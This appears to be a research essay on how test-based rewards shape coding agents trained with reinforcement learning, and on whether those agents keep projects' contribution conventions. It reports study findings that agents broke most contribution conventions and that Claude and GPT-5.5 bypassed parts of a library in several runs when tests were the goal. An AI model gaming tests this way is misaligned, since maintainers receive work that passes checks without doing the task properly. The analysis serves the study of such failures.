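Some errors in the reward may cancel out over thousands of tasks. One project's tests may reject a repair because its maintainers preferred a deprecation, while another's do the opposite, so the agent learns no general preference for either. This would help explain why models trained on the original SWE-Gym tasks still improved on SWE-bench Verified, although more than half of the tasks judged had unfair tests. But if no task rewards a changelog entry, no opposite error balances that omission. Nor does the pressure to remember a project's exact wording cancel out, because every task that tests for it pushes the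 agent the same way.

Another reply is that models learned many conventions from human-written code before reinforcement learning. If the reward neither encourages nor discourages a habit, the habit should mostly survive, and a penalty for moving away from the original model helps preserve it. The Microsoft study supports this, since Claude wrote its own tests and packaged the library properly when it had no test suite to satisfy. But the reply doesn't explain why agents without guidance broke most of the contribution conventions in RepoNormBench. Those models may never have had the habits, or training may have weakened them. To find out which, someone would have to measure the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

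METR expects better instructions to solve many of the problems its maintainers found. If an agent can do something but doesn't do it unprompted, asking may be enough, and written conventions do raise compliance. The Microsoft study shows that the effect depends on the model. One version of its instructions described the tests as a development aid, not the goal. Claude used the library properly in all three runs with that wording, but bypassed part of it in two of the three runs without it. GPT-5.5 bypassed most of the library in both of the runs where it had that wording and used the tests. Maintainers also can't write down a requirement that they will recognise only when a patch breaks it.
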